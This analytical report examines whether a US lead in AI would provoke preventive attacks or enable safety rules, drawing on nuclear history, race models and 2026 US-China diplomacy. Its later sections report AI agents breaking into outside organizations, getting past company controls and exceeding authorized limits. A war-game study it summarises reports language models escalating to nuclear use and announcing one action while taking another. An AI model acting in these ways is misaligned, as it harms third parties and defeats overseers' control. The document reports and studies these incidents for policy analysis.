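| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | No | Both attackers bombed nuclear sites |

States attacked three of the five targets without nuclear weapons and neither of the two that had them. These are famous cases, not a random sample. India considered bombing Pakistan's nuclear program in the 1980s and the United States planned to bomb North Korea's in 1994, but neither attacked. Including those cases would change the count for targets without nuclear weapons to three of seven. The closest to an exception among nuclear-armed targets came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's Dimona reactor, but that was during a war.

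The three countries that were attacked were also much weaker than their attackers, which complicates the comparison. The Soviet Union in 1945 and China in 1964 had no nuclear weapons either, but they had huge armies, and nobody bombed them. China today has both a nuclear arsenal and a large conventional force, so judging by these cases, a government would be very reluctant to bomb its territory. The United States is even better protected.

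Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear program of a country without nuclear weapons. A history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic target, and very different foreign policy interests each made this more likely. The target's conventional military strength made surprisingly little difference. Governments that felt threatened enough were willing to consider attacks that could bring them serious harm.

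If AI programs followed the same pattern, an American attack on a Chinese project would be more likely than the reverse, since only China is highly autocratic. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied targets that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. They also grouped actual attacks with cases in which a state seriously considered attacking but didn't, as when the United States deliberated over China's nuclear program.

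The attacks had mixed results. Syria doesn't seem to have rebuilt its reactor. Iraq responded to the loss of Osirak with a larger and more secret program, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the bombing made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a nuclear weapon. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were at war again. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly to stop weapons programs that turned out not to exist. Governments find it even harder to judge a rival's AI than to detect a nuclear program, so they could plausibly attack because of a mistaken assessment.

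Iran did not go to war over sabotage of its nuclear program. Years before the 2025 bombing, Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and assassins killed several of the country's nuclear scientists. Iran retaliated in limited ways. This fits the expectation that China would respond to a growing American lead with theft and sabotage first. Iran has also attacked data centers openly, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though it was already at war and wasn't trying to stop an AI project.

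### War to keep a monopoly

The RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this kind of history to AGI. It identifies four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*. A government has to consider how it expects power to shift, how well the available kinds of attack would work, what it would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Conflict here includes being bullied as well as being invaded, so a government that expects extreme demands once its rival is stronger has less to lose by fighting now.

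The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets them first will keep them. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies have, leaders will think they have time to catch up. Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive military action and concluded the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

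Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison about "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war. An attack can stop well short of a war. Delaney puts the chance that China will carry out attacks that seriously delay American AI at 42 percent, but his figure includes sabotage of the kind that Iran suffered without going to war, so it can be consistent with a low risk of war.

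The four variables suggest why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be the more likely attacker. A follower that attacks before AGI exists risks war over a forecast, whereas a leader that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and what it would lose by sharing it. The leader could also use its AGI to plan the attack and limit retaliation, which would make the attack more effective and less costly. In Powell's model, the two sides are about equally tempted to attack if war costs them the same. A leader whose strength is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 attacks when war costs less than about 1.8, compared with 1.6 for a follower about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The leader's greater willingness to attack would therefore come mainly from its lower costs.

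This complicates the hopeful scenarios, in most of which the United States gets ahead and then stops others from building dangerous AI. A rule that nobody else may train a superintelligence would also preserve an American monopoly, whatever Washington's reasons for it. If China broke the rule, the United States would have to choose between losing its monopoly and using force. Burdette and Demelash consider this the more dangerous situation.

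A low annual risk of war also adds up if the rule has to last. If enforcing the rule carried a 2 percent risk of war each year, the risk over 20 years would be about 33 percent. A leader could reduce the pressure by letting other countries have equally capable AI as long as they accepted inspection, since it would then have no monopoly to defend, but it would also give up the advantage that was supposed to make others obey.

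Because beliefs matter so much in this analysis, Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make officials better prepared, but it could also persuade them to go to war to avoid losing the race. Anthropic has spent much of the past two years explaining AI's potential power to Washington.

Uncertainty doesn't clearly make an attack more or less likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, another paper on preventive attacks, points out that not knowing what AGI will do might make leaders more afraid of it but might also discourage them from taking a large risk to stop it. In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the real danger, because governments will misjudge one another, and that a faster and more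 open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, partly because companies and governments in a hurry take fewer precautions. Burdette and Demelash's variables mostly support Brundage's view. Clearer information would prevent some mistaken attacks, but if it showed that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, it would make an attack more likely.

Karl Mueller's chapter in the same collection describes three ways to prevent an attack. A country can protect its AI projects so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or give its rival a reason to prefer peace, for example by sharing technology. Threatening to retaliate works badly against sabotage and assassination because the victim may not know who was responsible. Like Mazarr, Burdette and Demelash favor protection, so that no single data center is worth attacking. This would discourage a follower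 from attacking the leader, but it would restrain a leader that wanted to keep its monopoly only if the follower protected its data centers too.

### American plans and exercises

Some people in Washington already want the United States to prepare for a possible attack on China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the government rehearse how it would try to keep China from getting AGI and when it would step in. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked in the Obama White House. If a surprise breakthrough brings China close to getting AGI first, he wants the government to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centers, possibly before the AGI is finished. Officials would have to work out which sites to hit, with what weapons, and how likely the strikes were to start a general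 war. He also wants the United States to be ready to steal the AGI if China gets it anyway.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centers over what they might do later. Stokes proposes studying the option but doesn't say the United States should use it. Other parts of his CNAS report weaken the case for a strike. They argue that AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and that AGI isn't the main goal of China's AI community. If both claims are right, an American president who ordered a strike would risk nuclear war to stop something that might not be decisive and that China might not be trying to build.

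RAND has been running exercises on similar questions. In its "Day After AGI" games, participants act as senior national security officials, with someone playing the national security adviser, and advise the president on how to respond. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

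Many participants wanted to help American companies go faster, with more investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how to handle China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China's program or speed up America's, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first took the more aggressive options more seriously, even if these could make a crisis with China less stable, and wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures to save time.

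This matches what Burdette and Demelash would predict, since the participants' choices followed their beliefs about first-mover advantage. The report's main findings don't mention bombing China. But the games tested only the advice Americans gave. The participants didn't have to live with the consequences, and the Chinese program existed only as a line in an intelligence report, so the games can't show how Beijing would react to an American moonshot. They do show that Americans who expect to be overtaken don't simply accept it, which is some reason to doubt that Chinese officials would.

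In a second scenario, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Robot Insurgency game, rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. Attribution was a central problem because participants needed to know who was behind the attack before they could plan an international response. If a government mistook such an attack for sabotage by its rival, it might retaliate against a country that had done nothing. Girven, writing for RAND, describes the reports as growing evidence of how people reason under extreme technological uncertainty, but they are weaker evidence of what governments will do.

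### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used language models instead of human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

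At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and the other two happened because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose one.

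One of Payne's seven scenarios was a power transition. In one game, Claude played the declining power and beat GPT-5.2, the rising one. On turn 40, Claude announced that it would only posture with its nuclear forces, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike. It wrote in its reasoning that a "declining hegemon" that accepted its rival's territorial gains would suffer further losses around the world, which is close to the preventive-war argument.

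Deadlines also had a large effect on GPT-5.2. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, the median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost every game without a deadline against the other models and won three quarters of those with one. This looks like a state acting before it loses its chance. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

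These games are weak evidence about governments. The models learned about crises from human texts, including the theories under test, so a model playing a declining hegemon may be repeating what such states do in books. Every game also produced a winner, whereas real crises often end in a compromise that lets both sides survive. In 1962 Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Neither concession would have been typical of Payne's models. Payne notes that they used nuclear weapons remarkably often by historical standards, and he cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

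The results would matter more if governments started taking advice from such models. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, both countries arm themselves because their AIs tell them to.

### Rivals that fell behind

The hopeful scenarios assume that China would let itself fall far behind without attacking. Great powers have done this before. When the United States got the atomic bomb in 1945, Stalin could not stop it or, at first, match it. He ordered a crash program, using designs stolen by his spies, and tested a bomb four years later. In the 1980s the Soviet Union fell steadily behind in computing and economic output, then gave up its empire in Eastern Europe without a major war. In the 1990s American conventional forces became far superior to China's, and China responded by building up its military.

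The Soviet Union had reason to fear for its nuclear deterrent in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. Soviet leaders worried that the United States could strike first and then use the shield to stop any surviving Soviet missiles. They studied countermeasures, and at the Reykjavik summit in 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev tried to confine the project to the laboratory. They didn't attack, but the shield was many years away and plenty of experts in both countries doubted that it would ever work, so Soviet leaders had time to wait and see. China might not have that much time if American AI improved quickly.

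Other states have gone to war rather than fall behind. In 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the head of Germany's general staff, expected Russia to complete its military reforms in about three years and thought that if war was coming, it had better come soon. Japan in 1941 is an even closer parallel because the United States had cut off its supply of an essential resource, oil. Monteiro and Debs count Japan as a rising state, and it had been one for decades. But after the embargo its navy had enough fuel for only about two years, so its leaders expected to get weaker every month. They attacked a country with five times their economic output, although many of them doubted they could win a long war.

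Like the oil embargo, American controls on advanced chips are meant to keep a rival from getting stronger. But they are much less severe, because a shortage of AI chips doesn't stop China's ships from sailing, and China makes chips of its own. China also has a nuclear deterrent, which Japan lacked. A war like Japan's would make sense to Chinese leaders only if they believed that an American AI lead would soon make their nuclear forces useless or bring down their government. A 12-month lead gives them little reason to believe this, but they might if they thought the kind of superintelligence Aschenbrenner describes was close.

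The rivals that accepted falling behind also kept trying to catch up. The Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949 and China in 1964, and Truman and Johnson each chose not to stop them by force. A country leading in AI that wanted to keep all others from building superintelligence would have to use force or find a way to make its rivals stop without a war.

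## Can a leader turn its advantage into safety rules?

Under hegemonic stability theory, a leading state can make rivals stop without a war if it is able and willing to set rules. Scholars have tested this ability mainly in trade, and the closest case to a lead in AI is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The evidence on willingness comes from models of racing and from how companies and governments behaved in 2026.

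### Dominant states and open trade

Stephen Krasner published the best-known early test in 1976. He expected countries to open their markets while one state was dominant and gaining strength, and to close them as it declined. He measured openness by tariffs, trade as a share of national income, and how concentrated trade was within regional blocs.

| Period | Leading state | Prediction | Result |
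|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opening | Opening |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, declining | Closing | Closing |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | Closing | Opening |
| 1919–1939 | United States, rising | Opening | Closing |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opening | Opening |
| After 1960 | United States, slipping | Closing | Mostly open |

The prediction held in three of the six periods. It failed between the wars, when the United States was strong enough to keep trade open but raised its tariffs instead, showing the lack of will that Kindleberger described. It also failed in two periods when trade stayed open although the leader was in decline. Krasner thought governments keep old policies until a crisis forces them to change. Keohane argued that rules are much easier to keep than to create, so countries hold on to them after the state that pushed for them has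 weakened.

Later research questioned the link between dominance and open trade. Timothy McKeown (1983) found that Britain, at the height of its power, made little effort to get other European countries to lower their tariffs. Edward Mansfield (1992) found that world trade was highest when power was either very concentrated or widely spread, and lowest in between. If AI rules followed the same pattern, a moderate American lead could be worse for them than either a huge lead or none.

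Keohane's argument is more encouraging, since it implies that rules written during a short American lead could outlast that lead. But he limited it to rich market economies that already shared many interests, and the United States and China share fewer.

### Why a ban differs from a loan

Some AI safety work resembles the emergency lending that Kindleberger expected of a leader. If American researchers published a reliable way to control superintelligence, every country could use it.

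A ban on unsafe superintelligence works only if every country that could build one complies. However large the United States becomes, it cannot comply on China's behalf, so it has to persuade or force China to do so. The reasoning about size that makes hegemonic stability theory plausible for loans and open markets is therefore much weaker for this ban, which is the most important rule in the hopeful AI scenarios.

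Snidal's 1985 critique suggests that two states together might supply such a rule instead. Suppose a safety program costs 50 and is worth 100 to the world. A state with 40 percent of the world economy gains 40 and a second state with 30 percent gains 30, so neither will pay for it alone. If they pay 28 and 22, both gain more than they spend, even if no other country contributes. Each has to believe that the program would collapse without its contribution, which is easier to believe when there are only two contributors. In Snidal's account, a dominant state's decline can help, because the second state becomes too important to free-ride.

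In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber showed how a strong state can get others to join a new arrangement without threatening them. It uses what he called "go-it-alone power," the ability to start an arrangement that benefits it whether or not others take part. Suppose another country values the old situation at 10, membership in the new arrangement at 7, and being left outside it at 4. Once the arrangement starts, the old situation is gone, so the country will join voluntarily and still be worse off than before. Gruber's main example was Mexico. After Canada signed a free trade agreement with the United States, Mexico's leaders sought one too, fearing that investment would go north.

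Amodei's coalition would have this kind of power over many countries. A government in Southeast Asia or the Gulf might dislike American conditions but dislike being cut off from the best chips and models even more. Gruber's argument is weaker for China. The United States gains nothing from a safety pause if China carries on alone, so it can't credibly go ahead without China. China is also already outside the arrangement and has responded by trying to need it less. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent notes that Chinese companies have placed few orders for the Nvidia H200, the best chip they can buy under license, while China builds its own supply. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Washington may therefore have years of leverage left, but it has gained little so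 far by offering second-best chips.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to lead the negotiations, presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and hand over what it knew.

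The order of these steps was the main problem. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own program at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Truman told Baruch that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out controls. Giving up the veto also looked dangerous to Moscow, since the United States could count on a majority at the UN. During the talks, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN commission voted on the plan at the end of the year, and the plan went no further.

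*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They add that rivals can't be expected to find a proposal fair if it locks in another country's technological advantage. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe attribute the plan's failure more to growing hostility between the two countries, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They also stress that it was unusual for influential people to consider surrendering a monopoly at all, and they think a new technology can briefly make radical proposals respectable.

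No American offer may have been enough, because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own as much as he feared the American ones. Even so, the case weakens the expectation that a lead will produce agreement. The United States had about as large a lead in a decisive weapon as any country has ever had, and it offered to share the benefits and eventually to disarm. No agreement followed, and three years later the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly.

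Defenders of a decisive lead can answer that the US atomic monopoly was never decisive. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, too few to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Aschenbrenner wants an advantage that leaves China no hope, and nobody has tested whether a rival in that position would accept terms. The case does count against the more modest claim that a large but beatable lead makes a rival easier to deal with. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would be a lead of that kind.

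### How two rivals wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 22 years after Baruch's speech. By then the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, and neither side expected to disarm the other. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) describe the treaty as collusion between the superpowers. Each would lose influence if more countries, including its own allies, got the bomb. But neither wanted to hold its allies back while the other armed its own, so they agreed that each would restrain its own side.

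China's first nuclear test in 1964 and Soviet fears of a West German bomb made the danger more urgent. The United States dropped a plan for a nuclear fleet to be run jointly with its European allies, which removed the main Soviet objection. Afterwards the two governments sometimes enforced the rule together. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Western pressure stopped the test.

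Two rivals with a shared interest managed something that a single dominant state had not, as one would expect from Snidal's reasoning. Hegemonic stability theory is still relevant, since both superpowers dominated their own alliances and used that dominance to enforce the rule. But France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out of the treaty until 1992. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and his colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

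The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly bound weaker countries, so it is a poor model for an agreement between the United States and China to stop racing toward superintelligence. It is a much better model for limits on what weaker countries and terrorists can do with AI, and the two countries might agree on those long before they agreed to limit each other.

Inspectors would also have a harder job with AI, because a data center can serve ordinary customers one week and train a dangerous model the next, whereas enriching uranium takes large, distinctive plants. Hatz lists other differences that researchers have raised, including the leading role of private companies, the speed of AI development and disagreement over how dangerous it is. If AI can improve itself, the nuclear timeline of a four-year monopoly followed by two decades of negotiation would be far too slow.

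In another respect, limits on AI might be easier for the leader to accept than limits on nuclear weapons. A bomb can't get out of its builder's control by itself, so in 1946 the American arsenal threatened only other countries. If an American superintelligence might get out of control, Washington, unlike Truman, has a reason to accept limits for its own country's safety.

### "AGI realism" and its critics

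Two tenets of what Aschenbrenner calls "AGI realism" are that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. Some critics with a background in international relations think this view greatly overrates what a lead can do. They say that besides the best technology, a dominant state needs institutions that other countries regard as legitimate, allies who feel they benefit, and economic ties that are costly to break. The United States built all of these after 1945. If it damages them while trying to stay ahead in AI, it might have only military threats left to make others follow its safety rules.

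These critics also point out that the United States could dictate little even when it was strongest. In the 1990s it had no rival, but it couldn't get India or Pakistan to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or stop them from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. It later lost a 20-year war in Afghanistan against an enemy with almost no advanced technology, because it was never willing to commit everything it had. Some add that dominance provokes other states to combine against the leader. They credit this claim to power transition theory, but it comes from balance-of-power theory.

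The best reply is that these examples set the wrong standard. To make AI safer, the United States would need to enforce only one narrow rule about training the most powerful models, not run the world. It also has more control over the necessary equipment than it ever had over uranium. India could build a bomb with its own scientists and materials in 1998, but nobody can yet train a leading model without huge numbers of advanced chips. A few companies in the United States and allied countries control how those chips are made. The norms and international institutions that the critics prefer would also need somebody with leverage to get them started. Some critics concede that if superintelligence arrived as a sudden jump, it would clearly be better for the United States to get there before China.

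The reply is convincing for countries that have to import their chips. Against China it works only while Chinese chips remain far behind, and even then slowing China down isn't the same as getting it to follow a safety rule. Inspectors would have to go inside a Chinese lab to know whether it was training safely, and China would have to let them in.

### When racing stops paying

A state that could set safety rules might still prefer to use its lead to go faster. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models this choice with two identical countries. Each either develops AGI at a careful pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, which represents accidents, misuse and war. If only one accelerates,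 the careful country still has a probability x of being first, where x is less than one half.

Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent. This increase is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20), or 24. If c is less than 24, both countries race.

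If c is more than 24, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking away. But mutual racing is also stable, however large c is. Once one country is accelerating, the damage will happen anyway, so the other would only lower its own chance of winning by holding back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries would need a way to verify each other's restraint even if they agreed about the danger.

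This bleak result assumes that one reckless country does as much harm as two, and the study mentions that changing this assumption could change the strategies. If two racers caused twice as much damage as one, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 36 − c by holding back and 60 − 2c by racing. It would hold back whenever c was above 24, so both countries would be careful without any treaty. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether slowing only one of the two projects makes the world safer, which would differ between an accident inside one lab and a war between the countries.

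In a second version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then the countries earn income from ordinary AI. Abraham and colleagues find that holding back is easier if it earns more than racing. At present the reverse seems more likely, since faster progress brings in customers. If c is 30 and the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round, mutual restraint is stable only if the extra income from racing is below about 0.7 per round. If the chance is 50 percent, the limit rises to 6. So when AGI looks distant, even small profits from racing can outweigh a disaster that both countries would want to avoid.

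### What a lead does to each side

The RAND model has no leader, since its two countries are identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, includes one. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race or pause. If a country races and wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so W measures how much better it is to win than to lose. C measures the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

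If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With Δ at 0.2 and σ at 0.1, that chance is 88 percent. If the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, the laggard's chance rises from 12 to 38 percent.

The formulas in the appendix give the value that C has to reach before neither country wants to break a mutual pause.

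| Assumptions | Countries level | One ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent risk, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Risk only 5 percent | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Smaller advantage from winning, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| More uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

In every row, a mutual pause is harder to reach when one country is ahead. The laggard is the obstacle, because it expects to lose if both countries are careful and has the most to gain from a gamble. Under the first row's assumptions, the frontrunner will pause even while its rival races once C exceeds about 1.4. If the countries were level, neither would do so until C reached about 8.9.

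This supports Aschenbrenner's idea that a country with a lead can give up some of it for safety. But the same lead makes the other country more reckless. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the United States would pause and China would race. Above 3.6, the lead helps again. The United States pauses whatever China does, China's best response is to pause too, and a mutual race is no longer stable. Between equals, a mutual race would remain stable until C reached 8.9.

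On the first row's assumptions, a government would therefore have reason to pause if it thought human extinction was four times as bad as victory was good. That condition seems easy to meet, but leaders would also have to believe in the 15 percent risk. The paper's evidence that concern is rising comes mainly from open letters, Western opinion polls and government initiatives of 2023 and 2024. One of those initiatives was President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

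The model also counts slow, safe development of superintelligence as a "pause", so a country that pauses can still win the race. A complete halt would be much less attractive to the frontrunner. The countries choose only once, so China can't watch the United States slow down and then decide whether to follow.

### What the companies did with their leads

Anthropic wrote a version of this reasoning into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in the version that took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

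The change makes sense if a careful company that stops would only let a careless one take the lead. It also limits the promise to a situation that Anthropic may never be in. A significant US lead wouldn't satisfy the condition, because the competitor could be another American company.

The pauses that came next followed security incidents involving the companies' own models and didn't come from a comfortable lead. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. According to its report *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned run of that type on hold until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organizations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In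 late September, after more of its agents had got past its controls, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

In each case a company stopped because something had gone wrong, even though strong competitors were close behind. Such incidents make racing look riskier to companies, and in the moratorium model a higher perceived risk makes a pause more attractive whatever the size of the lead. Anthropic paused some training although its new policy probably didn't require it to. But a company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers also has legal and commercial reasons to stop for a while, so these pauses are only partial evidence of concern for humanity.

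The August pauses were also far shorter than the six-month stop Aschenbrenner has in mind, lasting only weeks, and they covered only parts of the companies' work. They suggest that fear can make a company without a lead stop briefly, but it remains unclear whether anyone with a lead would stop for long.

### The leader that refuses brakes

The US government has treated its lead as a reason not to add safety rules. When Trump and Xi agreed in September on a system for warning each other about AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to create new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That weekend he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes."

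A few days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. Its main commitments are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These could be useful, since outside auditors might catch problems a company would rather not report. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and it doesn't require any company to slow down.

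Trump was blunter about international rules at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the United States the world leader in superintelligence (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said that people had to be careful with its bad elements.

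This is hard to reconcile with scenarios in which Washington uses its lead to write safety rules for the world. The United States is ahead and can press other countries, but its president says he won't allow such rules, which looks like a repeat of 1929. A different president might decide otherwise, and the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may change what Congress does. Supporters of a lead could also say that six to nine months is too short to make anyone feel secure, and that a two-year lead would make Washington more willing to accept safety rules. Trump's own explanation gives little support to that hope, because someone who rejects guardrails to stay ahead will have the same reason to reject them when the lead is longer.

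Xi has meanwhile taken on the role Kindleberger gave the leading state, that of providing public goods. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country." He has also offered developing countries open-source models and proposed a shared cloud platform with the other BRICS members. Open-source models are a public good, but they aren't safety rules, and they may make dangerous capabilities harder to control.

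### What brought Washington and Beijing to the table

In the hopeful scenarios, China agrees to terms after it has fallen behind, but in 2026 the United States asked for the talks. A few days before the September summit, American and Chinese economic officials in New York discussed a channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*, 2026). At the summit, the two presidents agreed to set up the channel. The White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

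On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two governments to use it to alert each other directly to serious incidents and to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The purpose, he said, was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Even exchanging test methods may be difficult. Jeffrey Ding has studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz, Ding found that sharing complex technologies requires close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets.

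Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in a written statement. China's account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Nobody has published rules for the military agreement or a way to check compliance. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

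Two months of diplomacy produced a promised warning channel, a plan to compare test methods and an unwritten understanding. None of these limits what AI systems either country may train. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs were the main unresolved issue.

Shared fear explains the talks better than American dominance does. The American lead was modest, and the United States itself made the request, after a summer in which American AI agents had attacked real targets. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) also describes unofficial meetings where experts from both countries discussed the dangers they had in common. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons shows that such fears could produce a similar promise even before these events.

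There are two other possible explanations. One is that cooperation on AI was part of a broader thaw in relations. The presidents met three times between May and November, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that earlier meetings also produced a tariff framework and a longer trade truce. If both leaders wanted to show progress, an AI hotline may have been easy to announce. The other explanation is American pressure. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still agreed to keep talking. This helps Anthropic answer the charge that export controls rule out cooperation, but it is not evidence that the controls caused it. China made no visible concession in return for easier access to chips, and Bessent said that American labs still had to keep their lead.

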